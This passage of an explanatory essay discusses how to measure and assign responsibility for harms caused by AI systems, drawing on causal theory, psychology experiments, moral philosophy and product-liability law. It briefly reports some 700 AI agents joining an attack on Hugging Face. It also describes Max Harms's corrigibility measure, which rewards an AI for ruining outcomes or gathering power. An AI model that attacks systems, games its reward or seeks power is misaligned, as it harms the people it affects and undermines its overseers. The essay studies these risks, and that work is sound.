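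That job is hard to leave to any one company, because each knows too little about the others and has an interest in the answer. Williams and colleagues think that standards are more likely to erode if no regulator or other body monitors the total risk. Anthropic likewise thinks it best that third parties decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether the arguments are good enough. Such a body could use a baseline in which all the developers keep strong safeguards, which no company can bring about alone. In the example of the two companies and the attackers, the added risk is two percentage points against that baseline, but zero in each company's own calculation.

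## Does being replaceable reduce responsibility?

The two companies that dropped their safeguards could each correctly report a marginal risk of zero. If responsibility were the same as influence, neither would be responsible for an attack that followed. Yet together they tripled the risk, so a company can't show that it isn't responsible just by showing that it made no difference.

Causal responsibility is the extent to which an act was a cause of the outcome. Unlike influence, it can be high even if the act made no difference. Blame also depends on what the agent knew and intended, and on whether it had a good reason to act.

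A real case shows that causing an outcome can be different from affecting whether it happens and from being to blame for it. *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals* (Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan, 2013) describes a siege in London in which three police marksmen shot a barrister who was aiming a gun at the police. Each of the three wounds was enough to kill him, so he would have died without any one of them. The inquest still treated the shots as the cause of death, but it did not blame the marksmen because it found that they had fired lawfully.

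### Overdetermination and pre-emption

The simple test of causation asks whether the outcome would have happened without the act. This test fails in the siege because the death would have happened even if any one of the three shots had not been fired, so the test wrongly implies that none of them caused it.

One could defend the test by describing the outcome in more detail, since without the first shot he would not have died in exactly the way he did. Lagnado and colleagues object that people usually want to know why he died, regardless of the exact timing and wounds. But the detail can matter in other cases. If a rival's chatbot would have given the same bad advice to different users, the number of victims would have been the same, but the actual victims would have escaped harm.

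The test also fails when one cause cuts off another, which philosophers call pre-emption. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, so Billy's hits nothing. Her rock broke the bottle, even though his would have broken it a moment later without her throw.

A rival waiting to enter the market is a backup of this kind. If system S harms its customers while the rival's system is unreleased, the rival has no part in the harm, even if it would have caused the same harm in S's absence.

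### One developer and one ready rival

Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, deal with both problems by allowing some other facts to change before applying the test. An act is a cause if the outcome would have depended on it in some suitably altered situation, which they call a contingency. The fewer changes this takes, the more responsible the act is:

degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1),

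where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the act makes a difference. An act that is not a cause gets zero.

If a candidate wins a vote by 6 to 5, any one of her supporters could have changed the result by switching, so k is 0 and each scores 1. If she wins by 11 to 0, five others would have to switch before one voter's choice mattered, so k is 5 and each scores 1/6. Each marksman in the siege scores 1/3.

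A further rule prevents contingencies from making uninvolved events count as causes. If the act happens in the contingency, the outcome must happen too, even when events between them are set back to what they actually were. Billy's throw fails this test because if Suzy doesn't throw and Billy's rock misses the bottle, as it actually did, the bottle stays whole.

Now suppose that a developer releases an unguarded model and an attacker uses it. One rival was ready to release an equally dangerous model if the developer had not. Let A be 1 if the developer releases its model, R be 1 if the rival is ready, and B be 1 if the rival releases. Then

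- B = 1 if R = 1 and A = 0, and otherwise B = 0
- the attack happens if A = 1 or B = 1.

In the actual case, A = 1, R = 1 and B = 0. Setting A to 0 makes B equal 1, so the attack still happens. But if R is first set to 0, the attack depends on the developer. Because that dependence requires one change, the developer's degree of responsibility is 1/2. With four ready rivals, it would require four changes, and the degree would be 1/5.

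This calculation depends on which contingencies are reasonable. The rival didn't release anything, so one could hold B at its actual value of 0 while removing the developer's model, and the attack then doesn't happen. Since this changes no other fact, k is 0 and the developer scores 1.

Chockler and Halpern find the same ambiguity with Suzy, who scores 1 if the model includes which rock hits the bottle. They suggest excluding the contingency in which Suzy doesn't throw and Billy's perfectly accurate throw misses anyway, which brings her score back to 1/2. It seems just as unreasonable to imagine a rival that is ready, sees an empty market and stays out. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews a later version of the theory that considers how normal events are. On such a version, the case for a score of 1 would be stronger if the rival had often held back dangerous models.

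A score of 1/2 doesn't mean that the developer caused half the harm. The scores of everyone involved don't have to add up to 1 either, since each of the six majority voters in the 6–5 election scores 1. The formula also doesn't account for how likely a contingency was. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022), which applies the definition to groups of agents making a series of decisions, adds that the formula doesn't account for how many different contingencies there are.

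### Many copies

Suppose n copies of a system take part in something that needs only m of them. One copy makes a difference if exactly m − 1 others take part, so n − m of the others have to change. Each copy therefore scores

1 / (n − m + 1).

In the earlier example, 1,000 copies of S advised customers to withdraw money from a fund that would collapse after 501 withdrawals. Each copy's advice scores 1/500, but the policy they shared scores 1 because changing it alone would have saved the fund.

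About 700 OpenAI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). If we assume, for illustration, that any one of them would have been enough to carry out the attack, each agent's responsibility score is 1/700. The decision to run them all may score 1 if nobody would have run them otherwise.

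If the causal model includes the decision to run the agents, the score of 1/700 depends on excluding an unreasonable contingency, in which one agent acts even though nobody runs it. Allowing this would let a single change to the decision stop the other 699 while the remaining agent still acts, so that agent would make the difference and score 1/2. With that contingency excluded, stopping the other 699 takes 699 changes, and the score is 1/700.

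If OpenAI had run twice as many agents, each would have scored half as much, on the same assumption, while the decision's score would have stayed at 1. The copies' low scores are therefore a reason to look for a choice they all had in common, rather than to conclude that nobody was responsible.

### What the developer believed

Chockler and Halpern define an agent's degree of blame as the degree of responsibility it should have expected to have, given its beliefs before it acted. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, but only one has a live bullet and none of them knows which one. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. If each marksman thought he had a one-in-ten chance of having the live bullet, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

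Suppose the developer thought there was a 60% chance that a rival was ready. Its degree of blame is

0.6 × 1/2 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.7.

This stays at 0.7 even if it turns out that there was no rival, in which case the developer's degree of responsibility is 1.

A developer could therefore reduce its blame by persuading itself that a rival was close behind. An example from Chockler and Halpern suggests a remedy. A doctor gives a patient a drug that is dangerous for people with high blood pressure, and the patient dies. If the doctor didn't know about the danger, the degree of blame is zero given the doctor's actual beliefs. But a lawyer could argue that the doctor should have known about the danger and checked the patient's blood pressure. Blame is then high, because it depends on the beliefs the doctor ought to have had. Likewise, one could calculate the developer's blame from what a careful investigation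 of its rivals would have shown.

Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions and the alternatives open to the agent, and they say moral judgement needs both. Their "degree of blame" is therefore narrower than blame in the ordinary sense.

### Carpenters and gears

Psychologists have tested whether people hold replaceable contributors less responsible. In *If not me, then who?*, Wu and Gerstenberg (2024) asked some participants to imagine a village where a carpenter, a blacksmith and a tailor build a ship together. If one of them had been unable to help, the villagers would have asked others with the same trade. Other participants judged machines made of three gears, with spare gears available.

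Their counterfactual replacement model predicts that responsibility falls as the chance of finding a replacement rises. If replacement i would have been available with probability pᵢ, that chance is

replaceability = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

If three potential replacements would each have helped with probability 0.25, independently of one another, the probability that at least one would have helped is 0.58. If each would have helped with probability 0.75, it is 0.98.

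In each of Wu and Gerstenberg's three experiments, 100 participants rated responsibility from 0 to 100. The table gives the estimated difference in rating between a contributor nobody could have replaced and one somebody would certainly have replaced.

| Experiment | What varied | Fall in rating, people | Fall in rating, gears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Number of replacements | 28 | 42 |
| 2 | Number and availability of replacements | 13 | 19 |
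| 3 | The same, and the contributor's own availability | 16 | 24 |

Being replaceable reduced responsibility ratings in every case, but far from completely. Under the simple test, the ratings should have fallen to zero when replacement was certain. In the second experiment, a craftsperson with four readily available replacements still got an average rating of 63.

The first experiment couldn't rule out that participants were just counting how many people had each trade. The second makes that less likely, because a craftsperson with four busy replacements was rated 69.5, about six points higher than one with four available replacements. In the first experiment, the replacement model best fit the judgments of 32 of the 50 participants who judged people, while a model in which everyone who helped was equally responsible better fit those of the other 18.

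The third experiment tested the theory that people are more responsible if they could easily have acted otherwise. That theory implies, oddly, that a killer who wavers is more responsible than one who is completely determined. Wu and Gerstenberg found no support for the theory. Contributors who were likely to help all along tended to get higher ratings, although the effect was clear only for gears. If the same holds for harms, a developer that was always going to release its model cannot use its determination as an excuse.

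Wu and Gerstenberg later corrected their description of the method in *Corrigendum to ‘If not me, then who?’* (2025). They had reported assigning participants at random to judge people or gears, but in each experiment the first 50 judged people and the next 50 judged gears. This weakens any comparison between people and gears, but it matters much less for the main result, because each participant rated contributors with different sets of replacements.

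A bigger limitation for questions about harm is that participants assigned only credit, because the ship was always built and the machine always worked. People may treat blame differently. Wu and Gerstenberg expect replaceability to reduce blame too and cite an experiment on markets as evidence.

### The excuse in a market

In an experiment that Armin Falk and Nora Szech published in 2013, participants could receive money if they agreed to the killing of a mouse. Wu and Gerstenberg report that more people were willing to have the mouse killed for a given amount when trading in a market than when deciding alone. A trader can think that somebody else will make the deal if she doesn't, and this is easier to believe when there are more traders.

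The result shows that people may behave worse in a market, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the replacement excuse. A trader also shares the decision with a partner, bargains over a price and may see other people trading, and any of these could make the killing seem more acceptable. To test the excuse alone, an experimenter would have to keep the trade the same and vary only the chance that somebody else would take the participant's place.

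### Importance beforehand and influence on others

Lagnado and colleagues argue that people judge responsibility partly by how important a person's contribution seemed beforehand, and not only by how many changes would be needed before that person made a difference. They asked 40 participants to judge the responsibility of players in a game show, where a team might need every player to succeed or only one of several.

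When the player's importance stayed the same, ratings rose as the number of changes needed fell. They averaged 48 out of 100 for two changes, 58 for one, and 82 or 90 when the player could have changed the result alone. Ratings also rose with importance. When two changes were needed, the average was 31 for a player whose job a teammate could also have done and 54 for a player the team couldn't win without.

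Treating people as less responsible because they are replaceable can excuse them too easily. Suppose four laboratories know about the same dangerous flaw and none gives a warning, though a warning from any one of them would have prevented an accident. Each then has a degree of responsibility of 1. In the game show, participants gave a failing player a lower rating when any teammate could have won the game than when the team needed everyone, even though the player could have changed the result alone only in the first case. An observer who judged the laboratories the same way would underrate what each could have done.

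Influencing others, unlike being replaceable, increases the responsibility people assign. In *Responsibility for influencing others*, Hu, Gerstenberg and Wu (2026) ran three experiments, each with 50 participants who rated responsibility from 0 to 10. In one, members of a club voted on proposals after some had received advice from a mentor. Mentors who voted with the majority averaged 8.3, compared with 7.3 for members who voted independently and 7.1 for those who had received advice. Mentors were rated higher when more of the people they advised had voted the same way.

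Gears that could turn other gears also got higher ratings than the rest. In a third experiment, members who could see someone else's vote got higher ratings than independent voters, but that difference disappeared in a reanalysis that allowed for more variation in how participants judged each role, as did the apparent effect of voters knowing that others could see their votes. In all three experiments, those who could influence others still got higher ratings than those who acted independently.

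A leading developer may therefore have a weak excuse in saying that someone else would have done the same. If its release prompts rivals to follow, it has partly caused those rivals to exist. People who judged it as they judged the mentors would hold it more responsible because it had followers.

### "If I don't, someone else will"

The experiments are evidence about how people judge responsibility, but whether "someone else would have done it" is a good excuse is a question for moral philosophy. Lagnado and colleagues suspect that people are good at constructing causal models that favour their own side of a dispute, and it is convenient to believe that someone else would have done the same thing.

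In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), Bernard Williams gave the well-known example of George, a chemist with a young family who can't find work. A colleague can get him a job researching chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. If he refuses, the job will go to another chemist who has no such scruples and will probably do the research with more enthusiasm. If only consequences count, George should take the job, because his family will be better off and the weapons will probably take longer to develop.

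Williams objected that each of us is specially responsible for what we do, rather than for what other people do. If only the total result matters, George's work and the other man's are interchangeable, and George must give up a commitment central to his life whenever someone else's behaviour makes that useful.

Williams didn't think that this always settles the matter. In another of his examples, a captain is about to shoot twenty villagers, but offers to free nineteen if a visitor called Jim shoots one. Williams thought that Jim probably should, but denied that this was obvious. *Making No Difference* (2019), a set of Pomona College lecture notes, connects Jim's case to that of someone offered a job in a weapons laboratory, since both could say that refusing would make no difference.

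In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, Glover (1975) concedes that anyone who decides mainly by consequences will find the argument "if I don't do it, someone else will" very hard to challenge. He distinguishes it from other arguments that one person's act is insignificant, such as the claim that one's contribution is too small to matter.

Glover answers the argument from smallness by imagining a hundred bandits who rob a hundred villagers of their lunch. If each bandit takes one villager's bowl of beans, each does obvious harm. If each instead takes a single bean from every bowl, no villager can notice what any one bandit took, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concludes that small harms count in proportion to their size. This would apply to 700 agents that each did a small part of the damage. It is less helpful if one agent was enough to cause the damage and the other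 699 added nothing.

One reply to the replacement argument itself is that replacement is rarely certain. If George's refusal had a 90% chance of leading to an equally productive replacement, it would still prevent a tenth of the expected harm, which in some cases is a lot. A replacement may also start later or do less damage, which the formula for delay and quality takes into account.

Another reply is that a choice can have side effects. Glover describes "spirals", in which one person's choice makes others more likely to choose the same. An act that seems to make no difference then makes some (Pomona College, 2021). If George refuses publicly, other chemists may find it easier to refuse. Glover adds that acts of moral independence can reduce the social pressure on everyone else.

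These replies accept that only consequences count, so they fail if the replacement really is certain, immediate and just as bad. An argument from fairness avoids this problem. Glover notes that someone who stops helping to push a car makes the others work harder, while someone who doesn't vote burdens nobody. But a defender of fairness can say that it is wrong not to do one's part even if nobody else has to do more. On that view, a company that drops its safeguards while its competitors pay for theirs acts unfairly, even if the total risk stays the same.

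Glover discusses Williams's appeal to integrity as "the Solzhenitsyn principle", after Alexander Solzhenitsyn's idea that lies may come into the world, but not through me. A critic can object that this puts the agent's moral purity ahead of the people who will be hurt. The objection is strong in Jim's case, where nineteen more people would die if he refused, but weaker when refusing leaves the victims no worse off, as when a developer's rival would do exactly the same harm.

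Accepting the excuse from everyone also creates a problem. If two developers each release the same dangerous model, and each points to the other, nobody is responsible for a harm that they could have prevented together. *Quantifying Responsibility with Probabilistic Causation* (2021), which develops measures of responsibility for climate action, calls such gaps responsibility voids. Preventing every void can mean that some agents bear responsibility whatever they do. The two developers wouldn't be in that position, because either could have avoided responsibility by not releasing its model.

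Replaceability therefore seems more relevant to deciding what to do than to judging who did it. If the harm really is unavoidable, a developer has less reason to make a large sacrifice to avoid taking part. But if the developer causes the harm, the act is still its own, even if someone else was willing to do it.

### Designers, trainers, deployers and the system

The choice of divergence point determines whether "a replacement would have done the same" is available as an excuse. Suppose that S made an error in month 25 that harmed a customer, and that S would not have made it if the trainers had left out some outdated manuals. Suppose too that a rival would have made the same error if it had been on the market instead. The rival's readiness to enter the market counts as one fact that can change, while a scenario in which a ready rival stays out of an empty market counts as an unreasonable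 contingency.

| What is different | Whose choice changes | Would the customer still be harmed? | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody conceives S | The designers | Yes, by the rival | 1/2 |
| The training data leave out the manuals | The trainers | No | 1 |
| The developers withhold S | The deployers | Yes, by the rival | 1/2 |
| S chooses the best setting | The system | No | 1 |

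The rival lowers the designers' and deployers' scores, because their choices could have taken S off the market and let the rival in. It doesn't lower the trainers' score, because if they had left out the manuals, customers would still have used S, and S would not have made the error. The trainers' score would fall to 1/2 if, for example, a colleague would have put the manuals back. If the rival would not have made the error, all four scores are 1.

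Blame can be distributed quite differently from responsibility. The designers could hardly have foreseen this error when they conceived S, so their degree of blame, given their beliefs at the time, may be close to zero. The trainers could have checked the dates of the manuals. The deployers' blame depends on what the tests showed, or what better tests would have shown.

S can have a causal responsibility of 1 in the same sense that a gear can. To be blameworthy, it would also need at least relevant beliefs and the ability to act on reasons. Participants in Wu and Gerstenberg's second experiment gave gears lower ratings than people, and the researchers suggest that participants may have assigned some of the responsibility to the engineers who designed the gears. This is weak evidence because participants weren't randomly assigned, but the suggestion is sensible for S, especially if its training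 made the error almost inevitable.

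## How should a divergence point be chosen?

A court has to decide one claim and a funder has to make one decision, so neither can work with every possible history of system S at once. Four rules for choosing a divergence point look reasonable, though each gives a bad answer in some simple case. One could choose the latest change that would have made the difference, the smallest change, a change somebody could really have made, or the change the question names.

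### Late changes and small changes

The latest possible change, which Lewis's criteria favour, is a poor guide to what went wrong. Suppose S sends its wrong setting to the factory in month 25, the machines apply it two seconds later, and an engineer at the control panel has a cancel button. The latest change that would have saved the factory is the engineer pressing that button. An investigator who follows Lewis's criteria will study how quickly she reacted, and may never look at the training data or ask who decided that two seconds was enough time to cancel.

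A rule that prefers the smallest change needs a measure of size, and the measure can determine which change the rule picks. Suppose a bank's scoring system adds a point for every £1,000 of yearly income and a point for every year of age, and an applicant falls one point short. It isn't obvious whether earning £1,000 more or being a year older is the smaller change, but she can only work towards the higher income. Chakraborty, Pym and Caulfield write in *A Resource-Aware Structural Causal Semantics for Feasibility Analysis of Counterfactuals* that standard methods for advising rejected applicants search for a small change in the recorded facts that would reverse the decision. These methods can therefore recommend something the applicant has no way of doing.

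### What somebody could have done

Chakraborty and colleagues call this mismatch the intervention–feasibility gap. In a causal model, an analyst can set a variable to any value, even one that nobody could have brought about. Their main example resembles the engineer's two seconds. An alarm sounds, but the person in charge has too little time to abort the process, and harm follows. In the model, there would have been no harm if she had aborted. An analyst could wrongly conclude from this that she was able to prevent it. Chakraborty and colleagues would rather ask what left her so little time, such as the speed of the automation or the design of the warning.

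Their remedy restricts what counts as something an agent could have done, without changing the causal model. There must be a sequence of steps that would have prevented the harm. Each step must set a variable that the agent controls, be permitted given what the agent can observe at that point, and use no more time, money or other resources than the agent has left.

They apply this to a system that people can pause only if at least k of n designated people approve. Suppose there are five people and the threshold is three. An attack is under way, nobody approves a pause, and a loss follows. Setting the variable "paused" to 1 would have prevented the loss, but none of the five could have set it alone, because each can add only one approval. Any three could have done so together, provided the approval period was still open and each had the means to approve.

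Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility assigns each of the five people 1/3, because her approval would have mattered only if two others had also approved. An investigator has to consider groups as well as individuals, because one who considered only what each person could do alone would excuse all five and might never ask why no three of them acted.

The definition also requires only that a suitable sequence exists, not that the agent could have known which one it was. If a six-digit code would have stopped a machine and anyone could use the keypad, then by this definition a passing stranger who didn't know the code could have stopped it. A modeller can exclude this case by making knowledge of the code a condition for entering it.

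A bigger problem is that what people could have done depends on the date. Suppose the developers removed their means of overriding S in month 19. In month 25 they had no way to stop the error, but in month 19 they could have kept the override. An analyst can't use feasibility to choose between the two dates, and if analysts always used the later one, a company could excuse itself by giving up control in advance.

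Some counterfactual questions don't need a feasible change. Nobody in 1890 could have removed the railroads from the United States, but Fogel's estimate of their effect still makes sense. Feasibility matters when the conclusion is that somebody should have acted differently, or should do so next time.

### Replacing the wrong with proper conduct

It seems best to take the change from the question, as long as the question is specific enough. "What difference did S make?" specifies no change, so each side of a dispute can choose the one that suits it. Tort law, which covers civil claims for harm, limits that choice because the claimant has to name a particular wrong, and the defendant can dispute that it was a wrong.

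On the conventional view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* describes, causation in law combines two requirements, and only "cause in fact" is really about causation. The other, often called proximate cause, protects defendants from liability for remote consequences. Courts usually test for cause in fact by asking whether the injury would have happened but for the defendant's conduct. Robertson (2009) sets out how to frame that test carefully in a negligence case:

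1. Identify the injury.
2. Identify the conduct that the claimant calls negligent.
3. Imagine that the defendant corrected this conduct just enough for it not to be negligent, and change nothing else.
4. Ask whether the claimant would probably have escaped the injury.

The baseline therefore contains a defendant who behaves properly, rather than no defendant. Suppose a driver does 50 miles an hour where 30 would be careful, and hits a child who runs into the road. The child would have been unhurt if she had stayed at home, but it wasn't wrong for her to drive, so the comparison is with her approaching at 30. If she couldn't have stopped in time even at 30, her driving caused the injury but her speeding did not. Wright and Puppe (2016) write in *Causation* that the wrongful aspect of the conduct must have caused the injury.

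The rule still leaves some choice about the date. If the driver had kept to 30 for the whole trip, she would have reached that street a few minutes later, after the child had crossed. By that reasoning, nearly any speeding earlier in the day caused the accident. A Pennsylvania court rejected a similar argument in *Berry v. Sugar Notch Borough* (1899), in which a tree fell on a speeding tram. The tram would have been somewhere else if it had kept to a lawful speed, but the court treated that as chance. For the driver, the sensible divergence point is shortly before she meets the child, when a lower speed would have given her more time to stop.

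What counts as correcting the conduct "just enough" can also decide a case. Suppose S's developers never checked the age of the manuals in its training data. A brief check would have had a 40% chance of finding the outdated ones, and a full audit a 90% chance. If the law required only a brief check, the error would probably have happened anyway, and the claim fails. If it required the audit, the claim succeeds. The dispute over what would have happened is then mostly about how much care the developers owed.

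The legal answer differs from an influence figure because of the word "probably". The error caused a loss of 50 units, so the expected loss from the missing brief check was 20 and from the missing audit was 45. A court that applies the test strictly would treat those losses as 0 and 50. This may be reasonable for a single dispute, but a company that often skips checks with a 40% chance of success would never pay for the harm those checks would have prevented.

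### Design, warning and use

The kind of claim narrows the choice further. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes influential summaries of American law called Restatements. Under its third Restatement on product liability, a product is judged "at the time of sale or distribution", according to an NYU Law course outline (2014). The Restatement distinguishes manufacturing defects, defective designs, and inadequate instructions or warnings. A damaged copy of S would have a manufacturing defect however careful the developers had been, and the baseline would be a copy that matched the intended design.

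The baseline for judging whether a design is defective is another design. Under the rule that FindLaw's *The 3rd Restatement of Torts* quotes, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative could have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks, and omitting that alternative "renders the product not reasonably safe".

The error in month 25 could lead to claims about the design of S, the lack of a warning, or how a contractor used S on the factory's behalf. The factory lost 50 units and would have lost 20 with its usual setting.

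| Claim | When history changes | What replaces the alleged wrong | Factory's loss in the baseline | Loss due to the alleged wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defective design | Month 12, before training | Training without the outdated manuals | 0 | 50 |
| No warning | Month 18, at the time of sale | The same S with a warning, so the factory keeps its usual setting | 20 | 30 |
| Negligent use | Month 25 | The contractor checks the setting and picks the best one | 0 | 50 |

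The claim about the warning depends on the extra assumption that the factory would have read and followed it. If the factory would have used S's setting regardless, the missing warning made no difference.

These losses differ from the influence of each choice. Including the manuals lowered the total by only 26, because they also made S slightly more useful, which was worth 24. But the factory's claim is for the 50 it lost, and small gains to other customers don't reduce that claim. Those gains do matter when deciding whether the alternative design was reasonable. Giving up 24 units to avoid a loss of 50 seems reasonable if the developers could have foreseen the loss.

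The commentary *Restatement Third, Torts* calls the design rule by far the most controversial provision, because in most design cases the claimant must show that a safer, reasonable alternative was available at the time of sale. Connecticut's supreme court refused to adopt this requirement, which appeared in a draft of the Restatement, in *Potter v. Chicago Pneumatic Tool* (1997).

The requirement helps in choosing a baseline because the claimant has to describe the alternative product, rather than simply say that the actual product should have been safer. In cases about AI systems, this could be a heavy burden, since someone S has harmed may have no access to S's training data and no means of training an alternative to test.

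### When the maker can still change the product

Many AI systems change after they are sold, so the time of sale is a less natural cutoff when looking for wrongs. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) allows for this. It counts software as a product, and a product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. To decide whether a product is defective, courts must consider when it went on the market or into service or, if the maker kept control of it afterwards, when it left the maker's control. Being able to supply software updates counts as control, so for many AI systems that moment could come years after the sale.

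The directive would not cover the factory's loss, because it compensates only natural persons and excludes property that people use exclusively for professional purposes. So suppose that S also controls home boilers. S's information is correct when S goes on sale in month 18, but the boilers' maker lowers their safe pressure in month 20. S's developers hear about this in month 21 and send no update. In month 25, S chooses a pressure that injures a resident.

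S was safe when it was sold, so there is nothing to correct in a comparison at that time. (The Restatement covers failures to warn after a sale under a separate rule.) Under the directive, a maker can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on the market, but not if the defect is a lack of updates necessary for safety and supplying them was within its control. In that case, the natural baseline is a history in which the developers send the update in month 21.

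Under the directive, a product isn't defective merely because someone later sells a better one or releases an upgrade. The maker also has a defence if scientific and technical knowledge at the time of sale could not have revealed the defect. If the maker still controls the product after the sale, knowledge from that later period counts too.

The directive also affects who has to work out the baseline. The claimant normally has to prove that the defect caused the damage. But courts presume the causal link if the product is defective and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect. They also presume it if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the link is likely. The maker can rebut either presumption, but to do so it may have to show that the injury would have happened anyway.

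These rules apply to products that go on the market or into service after 8 December 2026. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* gives 9 December, which the European Union corrected in May 2026. If a system first went on sale earlier and has changed a great deal since, people may dispute whether the latest version is a new product.

### When the baseline is part of the system's goal

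The choice of baseline affects the system's incentives if designers reward it for the gap between the actual world and the baseline, because it can then widen the gap by making the baseline worse. In the Polish clinics, for example, an AI rewarded for how much better doctors performed with it than without it would have received more reward if their unaided performance had fallen further.

Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, found a severe case of this in his own work on corrigibility. Roughly, an AI is corrigible if it helps the people in charge of it to correct its flaws and doesn't resist their corrections. Harms proposed a formal measure on which such an AI would increase a person's power. To measure her power, he compared how good the world is by some set of values when her action expresses those values with how good it is when her action expresses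 other values, which he drew at random. In a simplified form, the measure is

power = E[ v(f(v′, v)) − v(f(v′, v′)) ].

Here v and v′ are two independent draws from a fixed distribution of possible values, and E is the average over those draws. The function f(a, b) gives the world that the AI brings about when the person's real values are a and her action expresses b. The outer v scores that world. The subtracted term is a baseline, meant to give a score of zero to a person whose choices have no effect.

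A small example shows the flaw. A person wants either tea or coffee, with equal probability. The drink she wants is worth 1 to her, the other is worth 0, and salt water is worth −10. The AI can tell from her expression which drink she wants. An obedient AI serves whatever she orders. A destructive AI serves salt water if she orders the drink she wants, and otherwise serves what she ordered.

| AI | Average before subtraction | Average of the subtracted baseline | Measured power | What she gets when she orders what she wants |
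|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obedient | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | The right drink, worth 1 |
| Destructive | −4.5 | −10 | 5.5 | Salt water, worth −10 |

The destructive AI scores eleven times as high. In the baseline, her order always matches her real values, so she always gets salt water. In the other term, her order matches them only half the time. But people usually order what they want, so in practice the AI would serve salt water nearly every time. Harms had assumed that the AI couldn't do much damage in the baseline, because it wouldn't know which values would be used to score the result. He later realised that it could choose something that was bad according to almost any values, and concluded that his measure rewards an AI for ruining the universe.

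The obvious fix is to drop the subtraction, which gives the obedient AI a score of 1 and the destructive one −4.5. Harms worried that under this version, an AI with unclear instructions might act on whatever values are most common, and perhaps gather power until the instructions became clearer. He recommended keeping the measure only as a cautionary example, though he still thinks corrigibility is a promising aim.

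If the baseline diverges before the system's first act and the system never acts in it, nothing the system does later can make the baseline worse. Let U be the value of the actual world and B₀ the value of this baseline. Since B₀ is the same whatever the system does, rewarding U − B₀ favours exactly the same behaviour as rewarding U.

However, an early date wouldn't fix Harms's measure. His baseline changes the person's values but not the AI's activity, so the AI still serves salt water there. The date matters less than whether the system's policy operates in the baseline.

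Even a baseline without the system is safe only if the system can't influence the estimate of that baseline. If the designers calculate B₀ from last month's customer records, the system may be able to lower it by changing what customers do. People may also prepare for a system before it acts, as when customers scrapped their old tools because they expected S.

Early divergence causes a different problem if the designers penalise any distance from the baseline instead of subtracting the baseline's value. The system then has an incentive to offset its own good effects, and it may also have to leave people unprotected from others. Harms's wider proposal penalised an AI for moving a person's values away from what they would have been if it had done nothing. A reader pointed out that the AI then couldn't protect the person from someone else's manipulation, because that manipulation would have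 happened in the baseline. Harms agreed, and added that the AI might even have to manipulate the person on the manipulator's behalf.

Harms suggested comparing only one short period at a time. He imagined an AI that has a tiny chance each minute of doing nothing for that minute. Its baseline is what the person would value if the AI had paused for that minute, so it could help her build defences over a longer time. The drawback is that small changes can add up, as with many releases that each add a little risk. A shift of one part in a million would hardly show in a single minute, but a year has 525,600 minutes, so a year of such shifts in the same direction could change about half of what she values.

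### Starting the clock at one date

When epidemiologists can't run a trial, they often describe the trial they would have liked to run and imitate it with existing medical records. Miguel Hernán and James Robins have developed this approach, which they call emulating a target trial. In a trial, researchers establish who is eligible, assign the treatments and start counting outcomes at the same moment, called time zero. An analyst working from records who uses different dates for these steps can find an effect where there is none.

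Suppose S has no effect on whether its customers go bankrupt, and that 10% of surviving firms go bankrupt every six months. An analyst defines a user as a firm that has used S for at least six months, but counts bankruptcies from the first day of use. No user can go bankrupt in the first six months, because a firm that did so wouldn't meet the definition. Over a year, 10% of users go bankrupt, compared with 19% of firms in general, so S appears to have nearly halved the rate.

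For an AI system, the divergence date can serve as time zero. The analyst selects cases using only what people knew by that date, makes the change, and starts counting from there.

This matters when a funder uses S to judge similar projects. The influence of conceiving S was +250, but that figure comes from a project that succeeded. Suppose half of such projects fail in month 18 and release nothing, after delaying the rival by four months. Each failure has an influence of −360. The expected influence of a new project in month 0 is then

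0.5 × 250 + 0.5 × (−360) = −55.

The figure of +250 is still correct for S, but it doesn't describe the choice the funder faced in month 0, when nobody knew whether the project would succeed.

### What to state with the figure

No rule for choosing the divergence point is right for every purpose, so a figure for influence needs a description of the comparison behind it. Li and colleagues require a similar description for training examples. For an AI system, six entries seem enough: the event that changes, its date, what replaces it, what stays fixed, whether others may respond, and the period counted. One could fill these in for S as follows, for a question about its existence and a question about its action.

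| Entry | Existence of S | Error by S |
|---|---|---|
| Event that changes | The founder never has the idea, and nobody else starts the project | S chooses a different setting for the factory |
| Date | Month 0 | Month 25 |
| What replaces it | No project; enough of its people and money go to the rival for it to finish in month 20 | The best of the four settings |
| What stays fixed | Events before month 0, customers' needs, and the rival's benefit of 90 units a month | Events before the choice, and how S behaves in every other case |
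| Whether others may respond | Yes: the rival starts earlier and customers use its system | No: customers and the rival do what they actually did |
| Period counted | Month 0 to month 30 | Month 25 to month 30 |
| Influence | +250 | −50 |

The entry for what replaces the event is the easiest to leave out, because "without S" sounds complete. An analyst should also show the most uncertainty here. For example, if nobody knows where S's people and money would have gone, the analyst could give both +250 and +610 for the existence of S.

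The entry for responses also depends on the purpose. Holding customers' behaviour fixed is reasonable for estimating what the error cost the factory. It would be a mistake in a study of S's reputation, because some customers might have stayed with S without the error.

If two analysts agree on every entry and still get different figures, at least one of them has made an estimation error. The disagreement alone doesn't show which, as Li and colleagues note about methods for training data.
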